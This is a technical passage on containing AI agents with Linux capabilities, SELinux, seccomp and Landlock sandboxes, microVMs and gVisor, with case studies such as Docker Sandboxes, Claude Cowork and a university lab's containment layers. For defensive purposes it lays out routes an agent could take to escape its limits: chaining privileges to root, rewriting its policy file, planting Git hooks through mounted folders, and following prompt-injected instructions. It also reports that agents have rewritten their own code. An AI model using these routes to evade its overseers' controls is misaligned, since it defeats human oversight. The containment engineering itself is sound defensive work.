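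Dividing root's powers cannot cap what an agent can do, but it does limit the damage from mistakes. Another commenter compared Linux with VMS, an older operating system on which about 6 of the 32 privileges led to all the others. In this commenter's view, the purpose of such a division is to keep programs from doing something unintended, such as rebooting the machine by accident. If an agent's account has only CAP_SYS_TIME and the agent runs a deletion command in the wrong folder, the kernel will still protect other users' files, which the same command would delete if run as root.

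### Settings that break the chain

Linux has four other mechanisms that block some of the ways a process can use a capability to gain root. They work best when the agent starts with no capabilities.

The bounding set is the oldest of the four. Once a process removes a capability from it, neither that process nor any it starts can put it back. Kerrisk calls the set a "safety catch" and notes that systemd, the program that starts services on many Linux machines, reduces it before launching some of them. The launcher has to do this before giving up its own privileges, because removing a capability from the set requires CAP_SETPCAP.

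Reducing the bounding set does not remove capabilities that the process already has. A capability left in the inheritable set can also return when the process runs a suitable program, so the launcher must clear that set too. Spengler adds that a process with a capability that lets it change the kernel could alter the bounding set itself. The bounding set also does not affect file ownership. Root owns most system programs, so a root process with an empty bounding set can still rewrite one of them, and another root process with full powers may run it later.

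SECURE_NOROOT, which the manual page lists as SECBIT_NOROOT, stops the kernel from granting capabilities merely because a process has user ID 0. If root runs the clock program with this setting on, the program gets only CAP_SYS_TIME. The setting applies to one process and its descendants, and a companion setting must lock it, or a process with CAP_SETPCAP could turn it off. SECURE_NOROOT has the same gap as the bounding set, because user ID 0 still owns root's files.

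The Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag* explains that once a process has set the no_new_privs flag, running a program cannot give it any privilege it didn't already have. Some program files, including sudo, are marked to run as their owner, often root, whoever starts them. Under the flag, the kernel ignores that mark and adds nothing from the file's permitted set. Any process can set the flag without special rights, its descendants inherit it, and nobody can unset it. An agent running under the flag can't gain privileges through sudo, even if an administrator has carelessly given its account permission to use it.

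The flag doesn't remove existing privileges, so the tester account's processes could still use CAP_CHOWN with the flag set. It also doesn't block privileges gained in other ways. A process can still receive an open file from a more privileged process, and the build agent could still have used the container-service socket to reach root, because the container service was already running with root's powers. The Linux kernel documentation also warns that the flag may stop some mandatory access control systems from tightening their rules when a new program starts, so a launcher that sets it too early can weaken the protection those systems provide.

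User namespaces suit the installer tests best. A user namespace gives a group of processes its own set of user IDs, so a process can have user ID 0 inside the namespace while the rest of the machine treats it as an ordinary account. The process can hold every capability there, but those capabilities apply only to things that belong to the namespace. The team could therefore let the tests change file ownership among a range of user IDs reserved for them. The policy file's owner is not in that range, so CAP_CHOWN would not work on the policy file.

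Linux has limited how far privileges can spread out of a namespace. Since version 4.14, if a process in a namespace attaches capabilities to a file, they take effect only within that namespace and any created inside it. Since version 5.12, a process has needed CAP_SETFCAP to map its parent namespace's user ID 0 into a new namespace.

However, since Linux 3.8 a process has needed no capability to create a user namespace. An ordinary process can create one, gain CAP_SYS_ADMIN inside it, and then use parts of the kernel that were previously open only to root. All namespaces share one kernel, so a flaw in those parts could put the whole machine at risk.

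An agent that needs no privileged operations can have most of these protections at once. Its launcher runs it under an ordinary account that owns nothing that enforces its limits, clears all its capability sets, including the bounding set, and sets no_new_privs. The agent then has no capability it could use to gain others. It could still reach root by exploiting a kernel flaw or by getting a more privileged service to act for it.

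### Administrative groups in Docker and Windows

Docker, widely used software for running containers, has a service of this kind. By default the service runs as root, and members of a group called docker can send it commands. Docker warns in its installation guide that the group "grants root-level privileges to the user". This is because the service will share any host folder with a container, as Docker's security documentation explains. The build agent's container-service socket was dangerous for the same reason. A member of the group can gain root-level privileges without holding any Linux capability or exploiting a software flaw.

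Docker also describes a way to put a password on the group, so that a developer's programs do not all have constant access to the service. It cautions that this "isn't a security boundary against malicious code running as your user". Such code can alter the developer's scripts or shell settings and wait for the developer to enter the password. A coding agent running under the developer's account could do the same. Programs still running in the background also keep their access after the developer closes the privileged shell. For stronger isolation, Docker recommends running the service without root's powers or putting it in a virtual machine.

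Docker limits root inside a container by starting the container with a reduced set of capabilities. It has supported user namespaces since version 1.10 but does not turn them on by default. Docker says one primary risk is that the default capabilities and shared folders may not fully isolate a container, either alone or combined with a kernel flaw. Cloud permissions can chain in a similar way, so that a right that looks narrow leads to control of the whole account.

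Windows divides its privileges differently, but Microsoft reasons about them in much the same way. Its security servicing criteria for Windows, last revised in May 2026, list the security boundaries whose flaws Microsoft intends to fix with updates. These include the boundaries between users, between virtual machines, and between the kernel and programs without administrator rights.

The boundary between an administrator and the ordinary Windows kernel is not on the list. Microsoft counts administrators as part of the trusted computing base because they can switch off security features and uninstall updates. The same reasoning appears in Microsoft's earlier *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (2015), which discusses a report that an administrator could perform an operation reserved for SYSTEM, an account Windows uses for its own work. The reply was that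 an administrator already controls the machine, so this was not a vulnerability.

Windows has two cases similar to the Docker ones. Members of the Hyper-V Administrators group can manage virtual machines without being full administrators, but Microsoft says no security boundary separates them from full administrators. Microsoft also does not consider Windows Server Containers, which share the host's kernel, adequate for separating customers who may be hostile to one another. It recommends containers isolated by its Hyper-V hypervisor for that.

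User Account Control, the Windows feature that asks for consent before a program makes system-wide changes, is also not on the list of boundaries. Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, says Microsoft introduced it in Windows Vista so that users could hold administrator rights only when they needed them. The design soon proved not to be a hard boundary, and Microsoft reclassified it as a security feature, which made fixing bypasses less urgent. Microsoft then built a replacement, Administrator Protection, and fixed all the flaws the Project Zero researcher reported, but as of 1 December 2025 it had disabled the replacement because of a compatibility problem. If User Account Control is the only limit on an agent running under an administrator's account, Microsoft does not promise to fix the ways around that limit.

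Landau, writing for the security company Elastic, points out that Microsoft requires signatures on drivers and blocks drivers with known flaws to defend the line between administrator and kernel, even though it says it does not treat that line as a boundary. These defences make an attack harder, but a defender who relies on them to limit an agent may find that Microsoft does not fix a reported bypass until a later version of Windows, or ever.

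Microsoft reasons from dependencies, as in the argument about chains of rights. Shielded Virtual Machines, a feature meant to protect a virtual machine from the people who run its host, depends on administrators being unable to compromise the host's kernel. Microsoft does not commit to preventing such a compromise, so it does not commit to servicing the feature either.

Microsoft does defend some limits on administrators. The exclusion covers only the ordinary kernel, not the Secure Kernel, which Windows isolates from the rest of the system. Microsoft also intends to fix flaws that would let an administrator export certain cryptographic keys in readable form. Both protections use virtualization, so a hypervisor enforces them from beneath the kernel that the administrator controls.

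## Holding the limit in the kernel with mandatory access control

Linux capabilities cannot limit an agent because so many of them can be used to gain root, and ordinary permission checks do not restrict root. Mandatory access control adds checks that restrict even root. Loscocco, Smalley and colleagues (1998) at the US National Security Agency (NSA) argued for it in *The Inevitability of Failure*, on the grounds that applications could not protect themselves on an operating system with only discretionary controls.

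Their objection also applies to the build agent's file permissions, which a careless owner, or a malicious or flawed program the owner runs, can change at any time. Under a mandatory policy, only an administrator can set the rules and the security attributes they refer to, so a program that misuses its user's rights cannot change either.

Loscocco and colleagues thought the danger was growing because "the distinction between data and code is vanishing". Their examples included Java applets and PostScript files, which look like documents but are programs that a viewer runs. Prompt injection blurs the distinction further, since even ordinary prose can change which commands an agent runs.

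The NSA researchers also explained why an application cannot reliably enforce its own limits. They divided application-level access control into an enforcer, which intercepts each request, and a decider, which approves or rejects it. An attacker can defeat this control by altering either part or the data it relies on, by impersonating the decider, or by bypassing the enforcer. The build agent's runtime is an application of this kind, and anyone who can act as builder can rewrite it.

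The paper argues from published cases, reports no experiments, and treats a secure operating system as necessary but not sufficient. The NSA later developed SELinux, which Red Hat includes in its version of Linux.

### One file access under SELinux

SELinux attaches a label to every process and file. A label has several fields, and most rules use only the type. In the NSA's *SELinux Security Policy Abstractions*, each process has a domain and each object has a type, and the policy specifies what each domain may do to each type.

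Suppose the team runs the build agent's commands in a domain called agent_t and gives the runtime's policy file the type agent_policy_t. One command gains root and tries to open the policy file for writing.

1. The command makes a system call to open the file.
2. The kernel checks the ordinary file permissions. If they forbid the access, the kernel returns an error and SELinux plays no part. The command is root, so it passes.
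3. The kernel reaches a hook, a point in its code where the Linux Security Modules framework passes the request to SELinux.
4. SELinux reads the label of the process, the label of the file and the object's class. The class here is "file", but it could be a directory or a network socket.
5. SELinux looks up this combination in a table of earlier decisions, the access vector cache. If the table has no entry, the security server, which holds the policy, works out the answer from the rules and stores it there.
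6. No rule lets agent_t write to agent_policy_t, so the kernel returns an error to the command and logs the denial.

SELinux logs nothing if ordinary permissions have already blocked the access, according to Red Hat's *Chapter 1. Introduction*. A defender who searches only the SELinux log will therefore miss some of an agent's attempts. ImperialViolet (2009), a programming blog, traces a permission lookup through the kernel's code, where each cache entry holds the permissions for one combination of labels and class. Even a request for a process's group number goes through a hook. According to GitHub's *Introduction to SELinux* (2023), the only security server is in the kernel, so an ordinary program cannot take its place.

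The two checks combine as follows:

access allowed = P(u, f, a) ∧ M(d, t, c, a)

P is the ordinary permission check, which depends on the user ID u, the file f and the action a. M is the SELinux check, which depends on the domain d, the type t, the class c and the action a. The kernel allows the action only if both checks succeed. Becoming root changes u, which makes P succeed for almost every file, but M doesn't depend on u. SELinux therefore applies the same rules to a root process in agent_t as to any other process in agent_t.

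SELinux also checks whether a domain may use each Linux capability, so it can stop a program from using one right to gain another until it has root. If the tester account's programs ran in a confined domain, they could use CAP_CHOWN on a file only if the rules let that domain use the capability and change the attributes of files of that file's type. The team would not write a rule granting the second permission for the policy file's type.

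SELinux's targeted policy confines most programs that run as root to do a task for a user, such as changing a password (Red Hat, *Chapter 3. Targeted Policy*). By default, though, all users are unconfined, including administrators (Red Hat, *Chapter 3. Managing confined and unconfined users*). An agent that a developer starts from a terminal would normally be unconfined too, so turning SELinux on does little to limit an agent until somebody gives it its own domain.

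### A policy for the build agent

SELinux refuses whatever no rule allows, so a policy consists mostly of permissions. Red Hat gives the example `allow httpd_t net_conf_t:file { read getattr lock ioctl };`, which lets the web server's domain read certain network settings. A much simplified policy for the build agent might look like this:

```
type agent_t;         # the agent's commands
type agent_work_t;    # the workspace
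type agent_policy_t;  # files that hold the agent's limits

allow agent_t agent_work_t:dir  { search open read write add_name remove_name };
allow agent_t agent_work_t:file { create open read write getattr unlink execute };

neverallow agent_t agent_policy_t:{ file dir } { write append create unlink rename setattr };
neverallow agent_t *:security { load_policy setenforce setbool };
neverallow agent_t *:{ file dir } { relabelfrom relabelto };
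neverallow agent_t *:system module_load;
neverallow agent_t self:capability { sys_module sys_rawio };
neverallow agent_t { fixed_disk_device_t memory_device_t }:{ blk_file chr_file } { read write };
neverallow agent_t ~agent_t:process { ptrace transition dyntransition };
```

A working policy would need many more allow rules, for example to let the agent run compilers and use the package cache. It would also need a rule that puts the agent's commands into agent_t when the runtime starts them.

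The agent may create, change, delete and run files in the workspace. The project settings are in the workspace too, but the team gives them the type agent_policy_t. SELinux checks a file's own type before allowing its deletion, so write access to the folder is not enough for the agent to replace the settings with its own.

The neverallow lines cover rights that would let the agent undo the rest of the policy.

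| Right | What the agent could do with it |
|---|---|
| Load a policy, stop enforcement or change the policy's switches | Replace or suspend the rules |
| Relabel files | Give the policy file the workspace's type, then edit it |
| Load kernel modules | Run its own code in the kernel and remove the checks |
| Use raw disk and memory devices | Change the policy file's contents on the disk without opening the file |
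| Control a process in another domain, or move into that domain | Use the other domain's rights to make the change |

SELinux already refuses anything that no rule allows, so the neverallow lines don't change how the kernel behaves. They guard against mistakes in later edits to the policy. The policy compiler checks every neverallow line against every allow rule and stops with an error if it finds a conflict. If somebody later gives agent_t write access to all files to fix a failing build, the policy will not compile.

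This check closes part of the gap Rashidi found, the lack of protection against policy authors' mistakes. It catches only the errors the authors thought to forbid, and it does not examine labels. If a script gave the administrator's home folder the type agent_work_t, the policy would still compile and the agent could write there. Some systems skip the check to save time when an administrator adds a policy module, so the team should confirm that it runs.

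### AppArmor, Landlock and seccomp

AppArmor, which Ubuntu uses by default, identifies files by path. An administrator writes a profile that lists the paths a program may read, write or run. A line such as `/srv/workspace/** rw,` covers everything in the workspace, so nobody has to label files. But one file can have several paths, for instance if an administrator makes a folder appear in a second place, so a defender has to check that no path in the agent's profile leads to the policy file. Red Hat gives this ambiguity as a reason to use labels. Labels can also cause problems, because a file moved into the workspace may keep its old label, and the agent then cannot use it.

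Landlock lets a process restrict itself without administrator privileges. The kernel then applies the restrictions to that process and everything it starts. The process can add restrictions later but cannot remove any. A launcher can therefore restrict itself just before it starts the agent's first command. These restrictions last only for the current session, and an agent that could edit the launcher or its settings could choose its own limits for the next one, so the agent must not be able to write to either.

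Landlock's rules only grant access, so a rule that allows writing to a folder allows writing to everything in it. To protect the project settings from the build agent, the team would have to move them out of the workspace or grant access to the workspace's other folders one at a time.

Seccomp filters system calls. Before starting the agent, a launcher can install a filter that blocks the calls for mounting file systems or loading kernel modules, and no process can remove the filter afterwards. The filter can check a call's number and its numeric arguments, but not a file name, because the program passes only the name's address in memory. Seccomp can therefore block access to whole areas of the kernel but cannot protect a particular file.

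A filter can also pause a call and ask another process, a supervisor, to decide. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a known problem with this. The supervisor reads the program's memory and approves the call, but the kernel then reads the same memory again, and another thread of the program may have changed it in between.

### Sandboxes for an agent's commands

Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock, a sandbox that combines Landlock, seccomp and a supervisor, for developers' own machines. An agent there may run dozens of short commands a minute, and the developer may not have root access. Landlock and seccomp enforce the rules that can be set before a command starts, such as which folders it may write to. The supervisor handles decisions that must be made while the command runs, such as whether a connection goes to an approved host. It copies the address, checks the copy and uses it to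 make the connection itself, so the command cannot change the address after the check. Sandlock refuses any operation it cannot check safely, and it will not start on a kernel too old to support all its rules.

The supervisor can also tighten the rules partway through a task. For the build agent, it could allow network access while packages install and block it before the tests run. It recognises the move from installing to testing by the next program's command line. Wang and Zheng caution that hostile code can rename a program to avoid recognition, so the kernel's rules must still contain the code.

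A task can also run in stages with different rights. In one of their examples, the first stage reads a private file and passes the contents to a second stage that cannot open the file. The kernel enforces each stage's rights but does not check the data passed between stages, so a compromised first stage could still send misleading text to the second.

Wang and Zheng measured Sandlock on one workstation. It added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a trivial command, in the median of 20 runs, and the same command took about 44 times as long in Docker as in Sandlock. A Redis database handled about 75,200 write requests a second under Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within the normal variation between runs. The median round trip for network messages that went through the supervisor rose from 20 to 55 microseconds. This delay would barely affect an agent, since a call to its model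 takes at least a tenth of a second.

The evidence that Sandlock confines programs is thinner. Its developers ran ten checks, such as trying to read a file outside the permitted folders or contact a host that was not on the list. All ten gave the result the policy required. But the checks only tested whether Sandlock applies its rules to direct requests, and none involved an attacker trying to break out.

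OpenShell, NVIDIA's runtime for agents, also uses Landlock and seccomp. According to NVIDIA's *What is the best way to isolate an AI agent* (2026), OpenShell's file policy lists the paths the agent may only read and those it may also write to. Landlock blocks all other file access. The agent runs under an unprivileged account without sudo, and seccomp blocks system calls that could help it get around the policy. OpenShell locks the file policy when it creates the sandbox, so changing it means destroying the sandbox and creating another. A separate proxy controls network traffic.

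NVIDIA calls this the strongest available way to separate an agent from the host's files, but its page is promotional and includes no tests. A virtual machine can put a second kernel between the agent and those files.

### Rules for tool calls

The kernel cannot determine whether a developer or a web page prompted the build agent to publish a change. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply SELinux-style rules to the tools an agent calls. Their system, SEAgent, labels each tool by what it acts on, how sensitive the action is, and whether the text it returns is trustworthy. It also keeps a graph of how information has moved between users, agents, tools and databases.

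Before each tool call, SEAgent compares the graph with its rules. One rule blocks any path from a tool that returns unfiltered outside text to a tool that takes a moderately or highly sensitive action. Under this rule, the build agent could read a web page or publish a change, but could not publish after reading an untrusted page in the same round of work.

Attacks never succeeded against SEAgent on two prompt injection benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. On AgentDojo, which has 74 tools, they succeeded 39.14% of the time against an undefended agent. But Ji and colleagues wrote their rules for the same kinds of attack they tested. They also used a language model to label the tools and corrected its labels by hand. The results therefore show that the rules work against known kinds of attack when the labels are right. In a separate test of 214 ordinary tasks, SEAgent wrongly blocked two,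 both because it treated text from Wikipedia as untrusted.

SEAgent is looser than SELinux in some ways. It allows any call that no rule matches, and a user who answers a warning with "always allow this pattern" adds a permanent exception. Ji and colleagues also assume that the tools are trustworthy and that an attacker cannot interfere with the running system. An agent with a command line may break the second assumption, because its commands could change the rules or the labels if they run under the same account as SEAgent. The process that checks the rules therefore needs to be separate from the agent, which the team could achieve by running SEAgent in its own SELinux domain and the agent's commands in agent_t.

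*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) checks access from outside the tool. It is designed for MCP servers, programs that give agents tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol and often run with all the user's rights. Each server has a manifest that lists the kinds of access it needs, much as an Android app declares permissions. The user approves particular folders and network addresses, and AgentBound runs the server in a Docker container that has access to nothing else.

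Bühler and colleagues tested AgentBound on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections and counted nine attacks that it could stop. In one, a maps server secretly switched to an attacker's address, and the container's firewall blocked the connection. AgentBound could not stop attacks that stayed within a server's permissions. For example, one server's description contained an instruction for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through a different tool, which required only access that the user had already approved.

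AgentBound can use a language model to draft a manifest from a server's code. The researchers sent drafts to the developers of 96 servers. Most did not reply, but 17 accepted the draft and four rejected it, and the paper's figure of 80.9% accuracy is based on those 21 answers. The containers delayed a server's start by at most about 0.4 seconds, then added less than a millisecond to each operation on average.

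A malicious server cannot rewrite AgentBound's rules from inside its container. However, the container installs the server's package before closing off the network, so code that runs during installation can contact any address. AgentBound also covers only MCP servers. The build agent has a command line too, and unless that is limited separately, the agent could use it to do whatever AgentBound stops a server from doing.

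### Whether the shared kernel is separate enough

All these systems rely on the kernel that runs the agent's commands. The main objection to mandatory access control is that compromising the kernel also compromises the policy. The policy, the process labels and the cache are all in the kernel's memory, so an agent that exploited a flaw to write there could change its own label or switch SELinux off. The Linux kernel is far from meeting Anderson's requirement that the enforcing component be small enough to analyze completely. It has tens of millions of lines of code, although a single machine uses only some of them. Bühler and colleagues count the kernel and Docker among the parts that AgentBound depends on. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from what Sandlock defends against and recommend a microVM for running hostile programs from several customers on one machine.

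The counterargument is that the policy removes most of the ways an agent could attack the kernel. An agent can exploit a flaw only if it can reach the faulty code. SELinux can deny it access to device files and unusual kinds of network socket, and seccomp can block entire system calls. Many attacks target a privileged service instead of the kernel, and a policy can contain those directly. In 2013, SELinux's developers ran publicly known root exploits against a version of Android with a mandatory policy. Several worked by taking over a service that ran as root, and the policy stopped them because it did not allow the service's domain to run the attacker's program. Those exploits were for old phones and were not designed to get past such a policy.

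The kernel protects the limit as long as the parts of the kernel that the agent can still reach under the policy contain no exploitable flaws. A defender can find out roughly which parts are reachable but does not know all the exploitable flaws. Reducing what the agent can reach helps even against flaws that nobody has found yet, but some of the kernel must stay reachable because the agent has to open files, use memory and start processes.

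The dispute therefore depends on whether the agent could obtain a working exploit for something in S. A mandatory policy will stop an agent from deleting the wrong folder, or from following instructions on a web page to edit its policy file, because neither involves an exploit. Code from a skilled attacker might contain one. The build agent installs packages that strangers wrote, so its team cannot rule this out. Its installer tests also run in a user namespace, which adds more of the kernel to S.

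Kernel lockdown, which Linux has included since version 5.4, protects the kernel from root. It blocks the built-in ways for root to change a running kernel, such as loading an unsigned module or writing to the kernel's memory through a device file. A stricter mode also blocks ways to read that memory. Root cannot relax lockdown without restarting the machine. To prevent a restart with a different kernel, the machine also needs Secure Boot, which lets it start only signed software.

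The build agent's policy already denies agent_t these operations, so lockdown mainly helps if an attacker takes over a root process outside that domain, such as the update service. An attacker who exploits a kernel flaw might still disable both lockdown and SELinux. A hypervisor runs beneath the kernel and can protect parts of the kernel's memory even from code already running in the kernel.

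## Holding the limit in a hypervisor beneath the agent's operating system

If the build agent exploited a flaw in its server's kernel, it could switch off the policy that confines it. In a virtual machine, the same exploit would give it control of only the guest's kernel. It still couldn't write to the host's kernel, the team's policy file or the production credentials, because the processor and the hypervisor restrict a guest's kernel much as a kernel restricts an ordinary program.

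### Why root in the guest is not root on the host

In a virtual machine, root's power comes from the guest's kernel. User ID 0 is an entry in that kernel's records, which the hypervisor doesn't check. The hypervisor allows or refuses a request based on which virtual machine made it, so becoming root in the guest gives an agent no extra privileges outside it.

The hypervisor limits which memory the guest can reach with a second set of tables. Programs refer to memory by virtual addresses, and a kernel keeps page tables that translate these into physical addresses, one page (usually 4 kilobytes) at a time. On an ordinary machine the kernel can point its tables at any physical page, so whoever controls the kernel can read and write all of memory. In a virtual machine, the processor translates the result again using a table that belongs to the hypervisor, which is called second-level address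 translation.

Let G be the guest kernel's translation and H the hypervisor's. A program in the guest that uses virtual page v reaches this host page:

H(G(v))

An agent that controls the guest's kernel can replace G with anything it likes. But the result is always a value of H, so the agent can reach only the host pages the hypervisor has listed for this guest. Suppose the hypervisor's table begins like this.

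| Page the guest's kernel asks for | Host page it gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5200 |
| 1 | 5201 |
| 2 | 9310 |
| 3 | none |

If the host keeps the agent's policy in host page 800 and no row leads to 800, the guest has no address for the policy. The guest can't add a row either, because the table is also in host memory that no row leads to.

Most of the guest's instructions run directly on the processor. When the guest tries to do something the hypervisor has reserved for itself, such as using page 3 or addressing a device, the processor stops the guest and switches to the hypervisor. This switch is called a VM exit. The hypervisor checks the reason for the exit, carries out or refuses the request, and resumes the guest.

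Devices work through such exits. The guest's disk is usually just a file on the host, called a disk image. When the agent saves a file as root, this happens:

1. The guest's kernel works out which block of its disk should hold the data.
2. It puts the block number and the data in memory that it shares with the hypervisor, and signals the virtual disk. The signal causes an exit.
3. The hypervisor checks that the block is within the disk image and writes the data there.
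4. It reports the result and lets the guest continue.

The request has a field for a block number but none for a host file name. Root in the guest can therefore overwrite every block of its own disk but cannot request the policy file.

Many real devices read and write memory without going through the processor, so a guest that controlled one could bypass the hypervisor's table. A team that gives a guest a real device, such as a graphics processor (GPU), also needs an IOMMU, which is hardware that applies a similar table to the device's memory accesses.

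### Full virtual machines, microVMs and gVisor

The hypervisor belongs to the trusted computing base, so Anderson's requirement that the enforcing component be small applies to it. On Linux it usually has two parts. KVM, which is part of the host's kernel, uses the processor's virtualization features to run the guest. A separate program, the virtual machine monitor, emulates the guest's devices. QEMU, the monitor most often paired with KVM, supports more than 40 devices, including sound and video, and can run almost any operating system.

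That flexibility takes a lot of code. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020), in *Firecracker*, counted more than 1.4 million lines in QEMU and another 120,000 in KVM. The guest can send input to the code for each emulated device, and a flaw in any of that code might let the guest affect the host.

Amazon Web Services developed Firecracker, a monitor for microVMs, to run programs from many customers on one server. It keeps KVM but replaces QEMU with about 50,000 lines of Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. In 2020 it emulated only network cards, disks, serial ports and part of a keyboard controller, and it could not run Windows without significant changes. Later versions offer more devices.

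Firecracker's developers also assumed that the monitor might have a flaw. Before the guest starts, a program called the jailer puts the monitor in a sandbox on the host, where it has few privileges and its own view of files and processes. The monitor can use only 24 system calls, while QEMU can need up to 270, and it can make only a fixed list of device-control requests. Code that broke out of the guest into Firecracker would still have to get past the host's kernel.

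The monitor also limits how fast each guest can use its disk and network because, as Agache and colleagues write, "we do not trust the guest to implement its own limits".

They gave guests virtual disks instead of shared host folders because file systems are large and complex, and a disk exposes much less of the host's kernel. A product that lets a user watch an agent edit files on the user's own computer has to share a folder, so it loses some of this protection.

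gVisor puts a second kernel between a program and the host without needing a virtual machine. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, no system call from the program goes directly to the host. A component called the Sentry, which is an ordinary program from the host's point of view, intercepts each call and answers it with its own code. If the agent asks for its process number, for example, the Sentry looks it up in its own list and the host's kernel takes no part.

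Some requests need the host. When the agent reads a file, the Sentry may make its own host system call, but the agent can't choose that call's exact arguments. A helper process, the Gofer, manages the sandbox's files. In the standard configuration, the Sentry can't create network sockets on the host. Root inside the sandbox can change only the sandbox's own version of settings such as the system time.

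| Arrangement | What answers the agent's system calls | What the agent can attack on the host |
|---|---|---|
| Container | the host's kernel | the host's kernel directly |
| QEMU with KVM | a guest kernel | KVM and the emulated devices in use |
| Firecracker | a guest kernel | KVM and a few emulated devices |
| gVisor | the Sentry | the Sentry, then the few host calls it may make |

According to the gVisor project, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host's kernel, which share no code, to break out of gVisor. However, a program running in gVisor can't use any kernel feature that the Sentry lacks. A virtual machine has a complete guest kernel, so the team can let an agent use all of it without exposing more of the host.

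gVisor's developers decline to say whether it is more or less secure than a virtual machine. They point out that some device emulation in the host's kernel is more complex than a simple system call, and that using virtualization hardware does not by itself make a system secure. They have an interest in the comparison, but the figures for QEMU support them. A defender has to ask which code on the host the agent can reach, and how much of it there is.

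Neither method reliably stops side channels, through which a program infers another program's data from its effects on shared hardware, such as small timing differences. Agache and colleagues say no single layer can deal with all of these attacks. Amazon turns off some processor and memory-sharing features on its servers to reduce side channels.

### Agents with sudo in Docker's sandboxes

When the hypervisor enforces the limit, the team can let the agent become root. Docker Sandboxes, a product for coding agents, runs each agent in its own microVM under an ordinary account that can use sudo. Docker's *Isolation layers* says that "the hypervisor boundary is the isolation control, not in-VM privilege separation".

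The agent can therefore install packages and change system settings without asking anyone. Each sandbox also has a private copy of Docker's container service. On the build agent's server, access to the container service amounted to root on the host, but here it gives the agent only root in the guest, which it already has through sudo. Network rules are on the host, where a proxy checks outgoing connections.

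The user decides how the agent gets its files. With a direct mount, the agent edits the host's own folder. In clone mode, the guest has read-only access to the host's repository and the agent works on a private copy, so even root in the guest cannot change the original. A sandbox can also start with no host folder.

A direct mount leaves a way around the hypervisor, because the agent can edit project files that run automatically on the host. Docker lists Git hooks, build scripts, editor settings and AI tool configuration. Changes to Git hooks are easy to miss because they do not appear in Git's usual list of changes. The agent can also change a file elsewhere on the host if the workspace contains a hard link to it, which is a second name for the same file. Clone mode prevents both problems, but the agent can still read everything in the repository, including password files that Git ignores.

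Other connections to the host need the same scrutiny. Local MCP servers run on the host with its permissions, so the virtual machine does not limit what they do. Agents in different sandboxes can share a store of skills (instructions and scripts), and an agent that can write to the store can influence the others. Docker describes this store as read-only by default in one place and as writable in another, so a team should check its own setting. Docker also forwards requests to the user's SSH agent by default. That program holds login keys, and any process in the guest can use it to sign with them, although the keys stay on the host.

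### The build agent in a microVM

Suppose the team moves the build agent's commands into a microVM and gives the agent sudo there. The runtime stays on the host and sends each command to the microVM. The hypervisor and its settings, which list what it attaches to the microVM, now help enforce the limit.

The trace now starts with everything in the guest, including its kernel. Whether it spreads further depends on how the team shares the workspace.

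| Round | Direct mount | Private copy in the guest |
|---|---|---|
| Start | everything in the guest, and the host's workspace with its project settings | everything in the guest |
| 1 | builder account on the host | nothing |
| 2 | policy file, runtime, hypervisor's settings | |

A direct mount again lets the agent act as builder through hooks in the project settings. In this example builder also owns the hypervisor's settings, so the agent could have the host attach another folder the next time the guest starts, even with the virtual machine working as designed. With a private copy, the runtime reads its settings from the original repository, which the agent can't change, and the trace stops inside the guest.

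The private copy simplifies other parts of the design. The agent can use a container service in the guest, so the team no longer needs the helper that started test containers. The installer tests can run as root and change the ownership of any file in the guest. Exploiting the guest's kernel gives the agent no abilities beyond those it already has through sudo.

The agent can still ruin its copy or propose harmful code. Its proposals leave the guest, so the developers have to review them as carefully as before. Docker advises users to treat an agent's changes like those of an untrusted contributor. The host's update service still must not install anything from the agent's package cache.

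### Anthropic's Claude Cowork

Cowork is meant for office work, and Anthropic did not expect its users to judge whether a command was safe to approve, so it set a boundary that doesn't depend on their approval. The first version ran the whole agent in a virtual machine on the user's computer, using the hypervisor supplied with macOS or Windows. The virtual machine could access no host files except those in a folder chosen by the user and a folder of Claude's settings. The user's credentials stayed in the host's password store.

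Of the six main isolation mechanisms, Anthropic relied mostly on the two that would still work if an agent became root, and deliberately kept the other four minimal.

Cowork's first version ran even the agent loop, the part of the runtime that calls the model and its tools, in the guest. Claude Code has a privileged process outside its sandbox that decides whether to confine each command, so an injected instruction or a careless approval can cause a command to run unconfined. Cowork's first version had no such process, so no part of it could grant the agent an exception.

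Anthropic later moved the loop onto the host to make Cowork more reliable. Before the move, the agent failed whenever the virtual machine didn't start, which made Cowork unusable. Now the agent can still answer the user and help find the fault. The code it writes still runs in the guest, and Anthropic says the move had minimal security impact because the virtual machine still controls the files and network connections available to that code.

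This reasoning covers only what runs in the guest. The loop now runs on the host, and the hypervisor does not limit any tool that the loop runs there. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers to the host, partly because some of them need to work with other programs on the computer. It treats them like any other software a user might install and lets administrators decide which to allow. Anyone assessing such a design has to find out whether each tool runs in the guest or on the host.

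Cowork can share a folder as read-only, as writable, or as writable without permission to delete. The last option would stop an agent from deleting the user's files by mistake, though the agent could still overwrite them. The host must also work out where each path leads before checking it, because a link inside an approved folder may point to a file outside it.

### Containment in a university laboratory

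In 2026, researchers at a university laboratory ran experiments with agents they expected to become root in their virtual machines. The researchers had seen agents rewrite their own code and assumed an agent could disable anything within its control, such as a firewall inside its virtual machine. They therefore put every limit they relied on outside the virtual machines.

| Layer | Where it ran | What it did |
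|---|---|---|
| Firewall | kernel of the machine hosting the guests | dropped all traffic from the guests except a few permitted kinds |
| Web proxy | separate machine | answered web requests from copies saved before the experiment |
| Internet cut-off | all three of the laboratory's servers | blocked outgoing traffic from the servers themselves |
| Launch permit | service on the machine hosting the guests | refused to let an agent start outside the virtual machines |

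Root in a guest could switch on IPv6, a newer version of the internet's addressing system, but the host dropped IPv6 packets regardless of the guest's settings. The firewall had to let web requests through to the proxy, so the researchers added two more barriers to the proxy machine. One answered encrypted connections locally, and the other blocked any remaining outbound traffic.

The laboratory also checked these rules from outside the guests. A watchdog program checked every 60 seconds for the rule that sent web traffic to the proxy and restored it if it was missing. Another program, which accepted no network connections, continuously verified all the containment rules. If any check failed, the permit service blocked further launches until someone fixed the fault. The permit was only a precaution against accidents, such as a researcher starting an agent on a laptop.

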